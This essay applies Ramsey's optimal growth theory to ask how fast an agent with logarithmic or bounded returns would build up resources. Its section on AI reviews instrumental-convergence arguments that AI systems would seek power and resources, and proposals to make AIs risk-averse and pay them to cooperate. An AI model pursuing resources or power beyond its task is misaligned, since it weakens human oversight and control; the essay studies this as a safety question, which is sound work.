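# Reinvestment, compounding and time preference: what decides how fast an agent builds up resources

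## Resources, reinvestment and time preference

An agent that holds resources can spend them on what it ultimately wants, or invest them to have more to spend later. A farmer divides the harvest between food and seed, and a company divides its earnings between dividends and new plant. Economists call the study of this choice optimal growth theory. It began with *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), in which the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. The paper had no initial impact, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) attributes to the Great Depression, when economists were concerned with idle factories. By the early 1960s it had become the starting point for work on long-run development. The same problem also arises outside economics. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in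 *Why wait?*, treat capital, the body mass of a growing animal and a natural resource in the ground as instances of one model, in which a stock grows by itself and shrinks as the agent draws on it.

For many goals, each extra unit of resources adds less value than the last. Suppose that every doubling of the amount spent adds the same gain, so that going from one unit to two is worth as much as going from one million to two million. The agent can still have reason to keep building up resources, because it can reinvest them to earn more. If its stock grows at a constant rate, the twentieth doubling takes as long as the first, so value rises steadily for as long as the growth lasts.

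### Stock, use and return

The *resource stock*, written W, is everything the agent holds that it can spend on its goal or reinvest, measured in one unit. *Use* is spending on the agent's final goal, which economists call consumption. *Reinvestment* means employing resources to obtain more resources instead of using them. The stock is an amount at a moment, whereas use is a flow, so much per year. The *return*, r, is the proportional rate at which reinvested resources grow, after wear and upkeep. In the simplest case r stays the same however large the stock becomes, and one line of bookkeeping connects the terms:

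change in the stock per year = r × W − use per year

A stock *compounds* when the additions to it also earn the return. At a continuous return of 10 per cent a year, a stock of 100 grows to 200 in about 6.9 years, to 400 in 13.9 and to 800 in 20.8, if none of it is used. The *doubling time* is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate.

The growth rate, g, equals the return only when the agent uses nothing. If an agent earns 10 per cent a year and uses 4 per cent of its stock, the stock grows at 6 per cent and doubles in about 11.6 years. The amount the agent uses each year doubles in the same time, because it is a fixed share of the stock.

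Measuring everything in one unit is a bold simplification, and the estimated return depends heavily on what is counted as capital. Economists who count only factories, roads, ports and buildings typically find that a country's capital is worth about three years of its output. If output is proportional to capital, that implies a return of about 33 per cent a year and a doubling time of two years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also counts education, health, knowledge and ecosystems, so it uses a return of 5 per cent, which implies capital worth twenty years of output and a doubling time of fourteen years. Anyone estimating a return for another kind of agent also has to choose what to count as capital.

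### Logarithmic returns and curvature

An agent has *logarithmic returns* when each doubling of the resources it uses adds the same amount of value. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes this in terms of inputs, which must double to get one improvement and double again to get another of the same size.

Logarithmic returns are one point on a scale that economists call *curvature*, written θ here, which measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as more is used. When use rises by 1 per cent, the value of an extra unit falls by about θ per cent. At a curvature of 0, every unit is worth the same. At 1, the logarithmic case, doubling the amount used halves the value of an extra unit, and at 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. The usual formula for the value of using an amount x is (x^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), which becomes the natural logarithm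 of x as θ approaches 1. The table applies this formula to an amount that starts at one unit and grows by 10 per cent a year.

| Years elapsed | Amount used | Value, θ = 0 | Value, θ = 1 (logarithmic) | Value, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 13.9 | 4 | 3 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 20.8 | 8 | 7 | 2.08 | 0.88 |
| 27.7 | 16 | 15 | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| 69.3 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 6.93 | 0.999 |

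In the logarithmic column, value rises steadily by 0.69 with each doubling, or 0.1 a year. The units are arbitrary, since multiplying every figure in a column by the same positive number wouldn't change the agent's choices, but the steps would still be equal. With a curvature of 2, the first doubling secures half of the most the agent could ever gain over its starting point, and after ten doublings only a thousandth of that gain remains. Value has an upper limit whenever the curvature is above 1.

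Ramsey would probably have objected to the logarithmic column, because it has no upper limit. He thought economic causes alone could supply only a finite amount of enjoyment, and he called the limit "bliss". That seems right for human enjoyment, but it is less clear for an agent whose goal is to produce as many of something as possible. A logarithm may also fit well over the range that matters, even if it is wrong for very large amounts.

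There is some reason to expect logarithmic returns in practice. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, predicts them wherever an area of work consists of many unlike, one-off problems, as research and lobbying do, and finds support in data on drug approvals, experience curves and the history of research. AI supplies another case. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* looks at a plot of one model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against the computing power that went into training and running it. Each equal step in accuracy took a multiplication of the computing power. (Accuracy stops at 100 per cent, so here too the logarithm can describe only part of the curve.)

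The effect of such a curve depends on why the agent wants mathematical accuracy. If accuracy is the agent's final goal, the curve describes the value of using resources, and the stock of resources can keep compounding regardless. If the agent wants accuracy because it brings in more resources, the curve describes the return on reinvestment, which falls as the stock grows. The doublings in the puzzle then no longer take equal amounts of time.

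### Discounting value, discounting money and the horizon

An agent that grows its stock has less to use early on, so whether growth is worthwhile depends on how the agent weighs early use against later use. Take again the stock of 100 with a return of 10 per cent. An agent that uses the whole yearly gain has 10 units a year for ever. An agent that uses 4 per cent of its stock each year starts with only 4 units, catches up after about 15 years and then pulls ahead. If the value of use is logarithmic and all years count equally, the second agent trails in total value until about year 30, then leads by a widening margin.

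A *discount rate* on value, ρ, is the rate at which an agent gives less weight to value the later it arrives. At 5 per cent a year, the weight halves about every 14 years. Ramsey's illustration used a much lower rate, about 0.7 per cent a year, at which the weight halves every hundred years. He also took the rate to be constant, because otherwise generations would disagree about the same plan. If people in 1928 applied a higher rate to their first fifty years than to later ones, they would weigh the year 2000 against 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher one. In the example above, the growing plan is better for any agent with a discount rate below about 6.5 per cent.

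A *horizon*, T, is a date after which outcomes don't count for the agent. People often call both a high discount rate and a short horizon "short-termism", but the two can lead to different choices. An agent that weighs all years equally up to year 20 and ignores everything afterwards would choose the level plan over the growing one. An agent with no horizon and a discount rate of 5 per cent would choose the growing plan, even though it gives each of the first twenty years less weight than the other agent does. (An agent with a fixed end date could improve on both plans, since both leave it with an unspent stock.) Ramsey's main problem has no horizon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a reason for that. A planner who stops the calculation at some date has to decide how much to leave in case the world continues, and cannot justify any particular amount without assessing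 what comes after that date, which brings the later period back into the calculation.

Ramsey distinguished discounting money from discounting value. Someone who can borrow and lend at an annual rate r must be indifferent between £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, because they can always exchange one for the other. They therefore discount money at r, however patient or impatient they are. Their discount rate on value can differ from r, because an extra pound may be worth more or less to them next year, depending on how much they are spending by then.

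For an agent on its best plan, the rate on money equals the discount rate on value plus the curvature multiplied by the growth rate of use. The second term is there because an agent that expects to be richer gets less from a further unit. Rearranged to give the growth rate, this equation is the Keynes–Ramsey rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies it to the assumptions of three climate economists, setting the return at 5 per cent in each case. Nordhaus assumed logarithmic returns and a 3 per cent discount rate on value, so use grows at 2 per cent. Stern also assumed logarithmic returns but a discount rate of only 0.1 per cent, so use grows at 4.9 per cent. Cline assumed a discount rate of zero and a curvature of 1.5, so use grows at 3.3 per cent. All three would discount money at 5 per cent a year, so that rate alone doesn't show which of them was the most patient.

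So an interest rate is poor evidence of impatience, and so is a choice between a sum now and a larger sum later. More generally, Tannira and Bettencourt show that slower growth in a reward looks to an observer exactly like faster discounting. The distinction also clarifies the old moral dispute over discounting. When Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible", he was objecting to giving less weight to later enjoyment, not to charging interest. Philosophers have mostly sided with him, while economists have tended to favour a positive rate. But predicting what an agent will do depends on the rate it actually has.

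### Why the question arises for AI

Researchers ask how AI systems' holdings might grow largely because of a claim called instrumental convergence, which says that agents with very different final goals would all find certain things useful, including resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard statement of the claim and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot that wants only to win at chess but would still benefit from more computing power, and from money for books and tutors. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents do not necessarily pursue what would be useful to them, since he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank. He adds that even if agents do tend to pursue power, this does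 not show how much of it they would seek. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but doubts how much it predicts, since one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Convergence alone does not imply any particular rate of growth, because it is equally consistent with an agent that adds 1 per cent a year to its holdings and one that doubles them every month.

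Omohundro expected agents to prefer acquiring resources sooner, so that they can use them for longer and get them before others do. This argument leaves out the present use of resources that an agent gives up in order to grow. Bostrom thought that expansion might continue indefinitely even under "steeply declining returns", provided that further resources kept getting easier to acquire. He allowed for exceptions, including agents without an easy way to expand and, in a footnote on developing technology, an agent whose very high discount rate discourages investment.

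Others have argued that diminishing returns could restrain an agent's pursuit of resources. Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, accepted that the drive for resources is general but argued that it is weaker than one might expect. Her example is an AI that wants copies of a certain genome, up to some small number. It would prefer a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 per cent chance of the whole, because a trillionth is enough to make all the copies it wants. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), also published by Forethought, proposes training AI systems so that resources have sharply diminishing value for them, then paying them to cooperate. An AI with the value curve in the paper's main example would prefer a 51 per cent chance of about $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe. That curve has an upper limit, and beyond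 $100 it flattens faster than a logarithm.

These are choices between gambles, and an agent can be cautious about gambles and still grow. An agent with logarithmic returns is indifferent to a bet that is equally likely to double or halve its stock, although the bet would leave it with 25 per cent more on average. This caution does not affect whether it would accept a certain doubling after a wait of seven years. That depends on its discount rate, its horizon and what it must go without in the meantime.

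## Why logarithmic returns can favour exponential growth

An agent with logarithmic returns has reason to wait for one doubling of its stock after another if five premises hold.

1. Value flows continuously from use, and at each moment it is logarithmic in the amount the agent is using then.
2. Whatever the agent doesn't use earns a constant return r, however large the stock becomes.
3. The return r is higher than ρ, the agent's discount rate on value.
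4. The horizon is long. (The derivation below assumes no end date at all.)
5. Nothing else in the agent's goal opposes growth. It has no objection to holding resources, for example, or to the means of getting them.

So the agent's best plan is to let its use and its stock of resources grow exponentially, at the same rate, for as long as the premises hold.

Reinvested resources grow exponentially because of premise 2, and premise 3 makes waiting worthwhile. Logarithmic returns, which appear only in premise 1, affect only how fast the agent chooses to grow. An agent with a different curvature would usually grow too, but at a different rate. Premise 1 fails if the agent cares only about one final date, and premise 2 fails if the return falls as the stock grows.

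The argument also relies on two assumptions that Ramsey stated. The first is that the community will always have the same motives, so no later generation will selfishly consume the savings. For a single agent, this means that it will still have the same goal when it uses what it has built up. The second is that no misfortune will wipe out the savings. Ramsey considered misfortune the most serious factor he had neglected, because wars and earthquakes destroy the capital as well as the interest on it.

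### Moving a unit of use from now to later

An agent with a stock of 100, a return of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 2 per cent can use 10 units a year without reducing its stock. If it uses one small unit less today and reinvests it for ten years, it will have 2.72 extra units to use then. The agent gives value ten years away a weight of 0.82. Because it otherwise uses 10 units a year at both dates, an extra unit adds the same value at either date before this weighting. The agent therefore gains 2.72 × 0.82, or about 2.23 times the value it gave up.

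It should go on moving units from now to later, but each one it moves makes the next less attractive. Present use falls, which makes a unit more valuable now, and later use rises, which makes a unit less valuable then. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the amount the agent is using. The exchange therefore stops paying when use in ten years' time is 2.23 times use now. The same reasoning applies to any two dates, h years apart:

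use at the later date = use at the earlier date × e^((r − ρ)h)

Use therefore grows at the rate r − ρ, which is 8 per cent a year in the example.

For other curvatures, the value of an extra unit is proportional to x^(−θ), where x is the amount used. The exchange then stops paying when the ratio of later use to earlier use, raised to the power θ, equals e^((r − ρ)h). Solving for the growth rate gives the Keynes–Ramsey rule:

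g = (r − ρ)/θ

This is Ramsey's argument, except that he moved a small amount of use by an instant rather than by ten years. He found that, on the best plan, the value of an extra unit must fall at the rate r − ρ, so with a curvature of θ, use rises at the rate (r − ρ)/θ. The rule also bears Keynes's name because he gave Ramsey a short verbal proof for the case without discounting. Ramsey noted that this proof fails once the agent discounts value, so he kept his equations. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (2015), finds the same condition at the core of the theories of household saving that economists developed in the 1950s.

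### How much the agent uses at the start

The rule sets how fast use grows but not the level it starts from. Use could begin at 1, 2 or 3 units a year and grow at 8 per cent in each case, and the agent would gain nothing by moving a unit from one date to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that infinitely many plans satisfy the rule, so choosing among them requires a further condition.

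With a stock of 100, an agent that starts by using 3 units a year runs out after about 55 years. An agent that starts at 1 unit a year never runs out, but it also never uses half of its original stock or what that half earns, so it could have used twice as much at every date. Only an agent that starts at 2 units a year uses its resources fully without exhausting them, and its stock also grows at 8 per cent.

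Economists call the requirement that rules out the wasteful plans a transversality condition. *High risk aversion Merton's problem without transversality conditions* (2025) explains that a plan that leaves value over at infinity is not the best one, because the agent could use slightly more now and still stay within its budget.

In general, if use grows at rate g, it must start at (r − g) × W to exhaust the budget exactly. For a logarithmic agent, g is r − ρ, so use starts at ρ × W. The same calculation applies at every later date to the stock remaining then, so the agent uses a fixed share of its stock each year, equal to its discount rate. In the example, it uses 2 per cent and the stock grows at the remaining 8 per cent, doubling about every 8.7 years.

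Near the end of his 1928 paper, Ramsey showed that in this case, with a constant return and a constant discount rate, the community should save a constant proportion of its income from capital. He stated the result only for curvatures above 1, in keeping with his view that enjoyment has a limit, but it also holds in the logarithmic case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the proportion is (r − ρ)/(θr), or 80 per cent in the example.

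The proportion doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so a poor agent reinvests the same share of its income as a rich one. With Stern's assumptions and a 5 per cent return, the best saving rate is 98 per cent, which the encyclopedia entry calls outlandish because it applies no matter how little capital the society starts with. That is a good reason not to apply the model to people near subsistence. The objection is weaker for an agent that has no needs beyond its upkeep, if that upkeep is already deducted from its return.

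An agent's resources grow if reinvestment would double them sooner than the weight it gives to later value halves. In the example, reinvested resources double in 6.9 years, while the weight takes about 35 years to halve. If the agent's discount rate were 15 per cent, the weight would halve in 4.6 years. A logarithmic agent would then use 15 per cent of its stock each year while earning 10 per cent, so the stock would shrink by 5 per cent a year. Ramsey wrote that a community in this position exhausts its capital, borrows as much as anyone will lend it, and falls towards the barest subsistence. Curvature affects the speed of growth or decline, but not its direction.

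### Why the return does not affect the share used

It may seem odd that a logarithmic agent uses 2 per cent of its stock whether it earns 10 per cent or 50. Johns Hopkins University's *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility*, a set of lecture notes, explains this with a formula for use at any constant curvature. It is an approximation when time comes in separate periods, and exact when time is continuous:

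use = (r − (r − ρ)/θ) × W

The return appears twice, with opposite signs. A higher return yields more on everything the agent holds, so the agent can use more now (the *income effect*). It also means that each unit held back provides more use later, which is a reason to use less now (the *substitution effect*). At a curvature of 1, the two effects cancel and only ρ is left. A teaching sheet from the University of Siegen gives the same result for someone who lives for two periods. With logarithmic value, the share of income they spend in the first period does not depend on the interest rate.

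The cancellation comes from a property of logarithms. For any fixed schedule of shares to use, a return of 12 per cent instead of 10 multiplies the amount used in year t by e^(0.02t). Taking the logarithm turns that factor into an added 0.02t, so every schedule gains the same value and the one that was best before is still best. Every schedule does grow faster, and the best one now grows at 10 per cent instead of 8.

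A logarithmic agent therefore doesn't have to forecast its return to decide how much to use, even when the return is risky. *An elementary approach to the Merton problem* (Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome, 2020) studies an agent that draws on its wealth while dividing it between a safe asset and a risky one, a problem that the economist Robert Merton posed in 1969. With logarithmic value, the share of its wealth the agent uses each year still equals its discount rate, however volatile the risky asset is.

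At other curvatures, the share an agent uses does depend on the return. Suppose again that the return rises from 10 to 12 per cent. An agent with a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 2 per cent raises the share it uses from 6 to 7 per cent, because the income effect is stronger. An agent with a curvature of 0.5 and a discount rate of 7 per cent cuts its share from 4 to 2 per cent. Both grow faster, but the second agent's growth rate rises much more, from 6 to 10 per cent.

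### Other curvatures, and when no best plan exists

The table applies the rule to a return of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 2 per cent.

| Curvature (θ) | Growth rate | Doubling time | Share of stock used each year | Share of income reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no best plan | – | – | – |
| 0.9 | 8.9% | 7.8 years | 1.1% | 89% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 8% | 8.7 years | 2% | 80% |
| 2 | 4% | 17.3 years | 6% | 40% |
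| 4 | 2% | 34.7 years | 8% | 20% |

More steeply diminishing returns slow the agent's growth because they make it prefer to use resources evenly over time, while a growing plan uses little at the start and much more later. But the growth rate stays above zero at any finite curvature, as long as the return is above the discount rate. At a curvature of 10, the stock would still double about every 87 years.

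At a curvature of 0.5 the rule fails, because it requires use to grow at 16 per cent a year, which a stock that can grow at 10 per cent at most cannot sustain.

Suppose the agent uses 4 per cent of its stock each year, so that the stock and the amount used both grow at 6 per cent. At this curvature, value rises with the square root of use, so it grows at 3 per cent. The agent discounts it at only 2 per cent, so each year is worth more than the one before, and the sum over all years is infinite. If the agent uses 3 per cent instead, the sum is again infinite, but the new plan eventually overtakes the old one and stays ahead. Whatever positive share the agent uses, it would do better with a smaller one, but a share of zero gives no value. There is therefore no best plan, and the theory does not predict what the agent will do, except that it will prefer more reinvestment in any comparison between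 two positive shares.

Herdegen and colleagues give the exact condition for a best plan to exist. With no risky asset, it is

ρ > (1 − θ) × r

For a logarithmic agent the right-hand side is zero, so any positive discount rate satisfies the condition. When curvature is above 1, the right-hand side is negative, and the agent doesn't need to discount at all. When curvature is below 1, the agent must be impatient enough to offset the return. For example, with a return of 10 per cent and a curvature of 0.5, its discount rate must exceed 5 per cent. Johns Hopkins University's notes express the same condition as a requirement that the rate at which the agent wants its use to grow be lower than the return.

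If the agent with a curvature of 0.5 had a discount rate of 6 per cent, it would grow at 8 per cent and use 2 per cent of its stock each year. A logarithmic agent with a discount rate of 2 per cent would do the same. Under a steady return, someone who watched only their holdings couldn't tell which agent was more patient.

### Upper limits on value, and satiation

At any curvature above 1, the value the agent can get at any one moment has an upper limit, yet in the table the agent grows for ever at curvatures of 2 and 4. This can look like a mistake, because an agent already close to that limit would seem to have little reason to keep accumulating.

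Whether to reinvest depends on how much an extra unit later is worth compared with an extra unit now. When the agent is close to its limit, both are worth very little, but their ratio can still favour waiting. At a curvature of 2, the shortfall from the limit is inversely proportional to use, so if use grows at 4 per cent a year, the shortfall halves about every 17 years. The agent gains less from each halving than from the one before, but it also gives up less to get it, because the units it holds back are worth less.

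An upper limit on value has a much larger effect on an agent that must gamble for growth than on one that can reinvest without risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers a society deciding how long to run an AI technology that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of human extinction. With logarithmic value (a curvature of 1), the society would do best to run it for 40 years. Consumption would then be about 55 times as high, and the chance of extinction would be about one in three. At a curvature of 2, where value has an upper limit, the society would do best to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. The society risks all future value for the chance of higher consumption, so it matters how much further value can rise. An agent that reinvests without risk stakes only the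 units it holds back, and the same change in curvature only halves its growth rate.

So a goal with an upper limit on value, like the one in Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs, would not by itself stop an agent from accumulating, though it could make growth slower than exponential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general version of the rule allows curvature to change with the amount used. Sustained exponential growth requires curvature to level off. Suppose instead that each further unit of use lowers the value of the next by about 1 per cent. Curvature then rises in proportion to use, and the growth rate falls as use rises. With a return of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 2 per cent, the agent raises its use by 8 units every year. This straight-line growth never ends, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

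Growth does end if the agent can reach a *satiation point*, an amount of use beyond which more adds nothing. Ramsey distinguished this from a limit that the community approaches but never attains. In one table, he supposed that a family reaches bliss, his upper limit on enjoyment, at an income of £5,000 a year. An agent with that goal and a return of 10 per cent would have no reason to hold a stock of more than £50,000. Its use would rise towards £5,000 a year and level off. Salamon's genome-copying AI also has a satiation point.

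How much this restrains an agent depends on how high its satiation point is. If that point is a million times its present use, a logarithmic agent growing at 8 per cent a year would take about 170 years to reach it, and for most of that time would behave almost as if the point did not exist.

### How much growth is worth to the agent

The Keynes–Ramsey rule identifies the best plan but doesn't show how much better it is than the alternatives. One alternative is to live off the return, using r × W each year and leaving the stock unchanged. Johns Hopkins University's notes call this amount the sustainable level of spending. If growing the stock is only slightly better than this, a small inconvenience could make the agent settle for what it has.

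*Macroeconomic Priorities*, Robert Lucas's 2003 address to the American Economic Association, describes a way to measure such differences. The gain from switching to the better of two plans is the percentage by which resource use under the worse plan would have to rise, at every date, to make the two equally good.

For a logarithmic agent the calculation is short. If the agent always uses a share s of its stock, the stock grows at r − s, and the value of use in year t is ln(sW) + (r − s)t, where W is the stock at the start. Weighting each year by e^(−ρt) and adding up over all time gives a formula that also appears, in a more general form, in Herdegen and colleagues:

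total value = ln(sW)/ρ + (r − s)/ρ²

This is highest when s equals ρ, which confirms the earlier result by another route. Living off the return means setting s equal to r, so that the second term disappears. Multiplying use by m at every date adds ln(m)/ρ to the total. The multiple that makes living off the return as good as the best plan therefore satisfies

ln(m) = ln(ρ/r) + r/ρ − 1

The term ln(ρ/r) is negative and represents the cost of starting lower. The rest, r/ρ − 1, is the gain from growth.

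With a return of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 2 per cent, the cost is −1.61 and the gain is 4. The sum is 2.39, so m is about 10.9, and growing is worth as much to this agent as a permanent, roughly elevenfold rise in its use. With a discount rate of 8 per cent, the cost is −0.223 and the gain is 0.25. The sum is then 0.027, and growing is worth a permanent rise of only about 2.7 per cent.

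The next table gives the multiple for several discount rates at a return of 10 per cent. For a curvature of 2, the same method gives a multiple of (r + ρ)²/(4rρ).

| Discount rate (ρ) | Growth rate, θ = 1 | Growth is worth, θ = 1 | Growth rate, θ = 2 | Growth is worth, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 810 times the use | 4.5% | 3.0 times |
| 2% | 8% | 10.9 times | 4% | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 5% | 1.36 times | 2.5% | 1.13 times |
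| 8% | 2% | 1.027 times | 1% | 1.013 times |

An upper limit on value makes the incentive to grow much weaker. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, an agent with a curvature of 2 grows half as fast as a logarithmic one, but growth is worth only as much to it as 80 per cent more use, compared with eleven times as much use for the logarithmic agent. The size of the stock drops out of both formulas, so the incentive is proportionally as strong for an agent with a stock of 100 as for one with a million.

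For human economies, Córdoba and Verdier (2005) estimate in *On the Welfare Gains of Growth and Welfare Costs of Inequality* that economic growth is worth a permanent 26 per cent rise in consumption per person. Lucas reviews studies of what would happen if the United States stopped taxing income from capital. Consumption would eventually be 7.5 to 15 per cent higher, but only after a period of high investment and low consumption. Allowing for that period, the gain is perhaps 2 to 4 per cent. The agent with a discount rate of 8 per cent is in a similar position, because its early sacrifices cancel most of its later gains.

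The agent with a discount rate of 2 per cent also waits a long time to benefit. It cuts its use from 10 units a year to 2 and takes about 20 years to get back to 10. Its cumulative discounted value stays below that of living off the return until about year 48. Almost all of the elevenfold gain comes in the very long run, so the gain depends heavily on premise 4 and on the agent surviving to use what it has built up.

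The incentive to grow weakens quickly as the discount rate approaches the return. When the two are close, halving the gap between them halves the growth rate but cuts the gain from growing to about a quarter. Exponential growth can therefore be an agent's best plan even when the agent has little reason to follow it. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a logarithmic agent's stock would still double every 35 years, but if growing reduced its use by 3 per cent at every date, say because a larger stock needs guarding, it would do better to live off its return. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the reduction would have to be more than nine-tenths for living off the return to be better.

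Growing could also lower the agent's return, for instance if other parties charged a growing agent more for what it buys. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, growing would remain the better plan unless it cut the return from 10 per cent to below about 5.2 per cent. With a discount rate of 8 per cent, a cut to just under 9.8 per cent would be enough to make growing the worse plan.

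## Continuous use, a single use and the length of the horizon

Two of the premises behind exponential growth are that value flows continuously from use and that the horizon is long. If either fails, an agent with logarithmic returns may grow faster, stop growing at a definite size or never grow. The examples below keep the return at 10 per cent and, where the agent discounts, the discount rate at 2 per cent.

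### Value only at a final date

Some agents care only about what they hold on one fixed date, like a fund that pays out everything on its closing day. Using resources earlier has no value to such an agent, and each unit used 30 years before that date leaves it with about 20 fewer units at the end. Its best plan is to reinvest everything until then, so a stock of 100 grows to about 14,800 in 50 years.

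When returns are safe, curvature does not affect this choice, because every agent that prefers more to less on the final date would choose the same plan. The discount rate does not affect it either, since it only scales a single payoff. The agent therefore grows at the full 10 per cent, while a logarithmic agent with continuous use grows at 8.

Curvature does affect how much the agent would give up to keep growing. With logarithmic value, the tenth doubling is worth as much as the first. At a curvature of 2, it is worth about one five-hundredth as much, so a slight loss or risk could outweigh it. The plan also assumes that the agent can turn its stock into what it wants at the last moment. If the conversion takes two years, the agent has to stop reinvesting two years early.

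### A single use at a time the agent chooses

Suppose the agent will use its whole stock at once but can choose when. Under Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for such decisions, the agent waits while the reward's proportional growth rate exceeds the discount rate and acts when the two rates are equal.

With logarithmic returns the reward is ln W, where W is the stock as a multiple of the amount at which the payoff is zero. A return of 10 per cent adds 0.1 to this reward every year. That is growth of 10 per cent when the reward is 1, but only 5 per cent when it is 2 and 2 per cent when it is 5. At 5, growth in the reward only just makes up for discounting, and after that it falls short. In general, the agent stops growing when

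ln W = r/ρ

In the example, W is then about 148. The stopping point depends heavily on the discount rate. The agent would stop at 7.4 times the zero-payoff amount if the rate were 5 per cent, and at about 22,000 times that amount if it were 1 per cent.

The return has less influence on the length of the wait. An agent that starts at the zero-payoff amount waits 1/ρ years, or 50 years in the example, whether it earns 10 per cent or 20. Tannira and Bettencourt derive this waiting time for any reward that grows linearly over time, as the logarithm of an exponentially growing stock does.

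The zero point had no effect on an agent with continuous use. Adding the same fixed amount to the value of every moment raises the value of every plan equally, so the best plan stays the same. An agent with a single use receives the fixed amount only when it acts, and discounting makes that amount worth more the sooner it arrives. A higher payoff at every stock size therefore gives this agent a reason to act sooner. The table shows how long an agent with a stock of 100 would wait.

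| Amount at which the payoff is zero | Wait | Stock when the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 100 |
| 1 | 4 years | 148 |
| 10 | 27 years | 1,484 |
| 100 | 50 years | 14,841 |

The agent's goal determines the zero point, which is the amount of resources whose use would be worth no more to the agent than never acting. Predicting when an agent with logarithmic returns will act also requires knowing its zero point.

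The zero point matters whenever an agent chooses how long something lasts. *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans's Nobel lecture (1975), considers a population living off a resource that it can neither recycle nor replace. When the resource runs out, everyone dies. Higher use per person shortens the population's survival, so the best level depends on how good a year of life is compared with no life. Koopmans set the zero at the least a person can survive on. Without discounting, the best plan then gets as much value as possible from each unit of the resource. If value is logarithmic, each person uses 2.72 times the subsistence amount every year until nothing is left.

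Changing the curvature affects the behaviour of a single-use agent much more than that of a continuous-use agent. At a curvature of 2, the single-use agent stops at only 6 times the zero-payoff amount, after about 18 years. At a curvature of 0.5, it never stops, because its payoff always grows by more than 5 per cent a year. It stops only if the discount rate exceeds (1 − θ) × r, the same condition as in the continuous case.

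### Why an agent with continuous use does not stop

Tannira and Bettencourt call a decision with a single moment of use a *point problem* and one with continuous use a *path problem*. An agent faces a path problem if it can divide its stock and each extra unit it uses at one time adds less value than the last. Using everything at once would then be wasteful, so the agent spreads its use over time as the Keynes–Ramsey rule requires. If value is proportional to use, the agent has no reason to spread its use and uses the whole stock at the best moment.

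Their biological example has both kinds of solution. An animal divides its energy between growing and producing offspring, and further growth brings in less extra energy as the animal gets larger. If the number of offspring is proportional to the energy spent on them, the animal should put all its energy into growth until it reaches a certain size, then all of it into reproduction. If offspring in larger clutches survive less well, it should grow and reproduce at the same time.

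An agent with logarithmic returns therefore faces a point problem only if something prevents it from dividing its use, such as a project that it can launch only once. Each year of waiting delays the entire payoff. The loss from that delay is ρ × ln W, which rises as the stock grows until it reaches the gain from another year's growth, which stays at r.

An agent with continuous use gives up only some of its present use. As it becomes richer, what it loses by holding a unit back falls in step with what it gains. Its reason to grow is therefore as strong at 148 times its original stock as it was at the start, so it keeps growing at 8 per cent a year.

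### Continuous use with a known end date

Suppose an agent with continuous use has a fixed horizon, doesn't discount and has logarithmic value. The Keynes–Ramsey rule then requires use to grow at the full return of 10 per cent a year. The agent can do this by dividing its stock into equal parts, one for each year it has left, and reinvesting each part until its year comes. With a stock of 100 units and a horizon of 100 years, it sets aside one unit for each year. The unit for year 60 grows to about 400 units before the agent uses it.

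The same division is best at every later date t, which gives

use per year = W/(T − t)

The stock brings in r × W a year, so it grows only while the time left is longer than 1/r, which is 10 years at a return of 10 per cent. The agent with a horizon of 100 years builds up its stock until year 90, when it holds about 810 times what it started with, and then runs it down to nothing. The agent's use rises throughout, even while the stock is falling. With a horizon of 50 years, the stock peaks at about 11 times the starting amount, and with 20 years at only 1.36 times. If the horizon is 10 years or less, the stock never grows.

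A reinvested stock doubles in about 0.69/r years, so 1/r is about 1.44 doubling times. Whether a horizon is short therefore depends on how fast the agent's stock could grow. At a return of 5 per cent, an agent has no reason to enlarge its stock unless its horizon is longer than 20 years. If it could double its stock every week, a horizon of just over ten days would be enough.

Discounting and curvature change this threshold, though not drastically unless the discount rate is close to the return. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, a logarithmic agent's stock grows while more than about 11 years remain, and at 8 per cent while more than 20 remain. For an undiscounted agent with a curvature of 2, the threshold is about 14 years.

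The next table compares four agents that each start with a stock of 1. For the single-use agent, that is also the amount at which the payoff is zero.

| Year | Value only in year 100 | Single use, ρ = 2% | Continuous use, ρ = 2%, no end date | Continuous use, no discounting, end in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 148 | 148, then used | 55 | 74 |
| 90 | 8,103 | 0 | 1,339 | 810 |
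| 100 | 22,026 | 0 | 2,981 | 0 |

After ten years the four stocks are still fairly close together, so someone who saw only that decade would have trouble telling which agent would stop, which would spend everything and which would grow forever.

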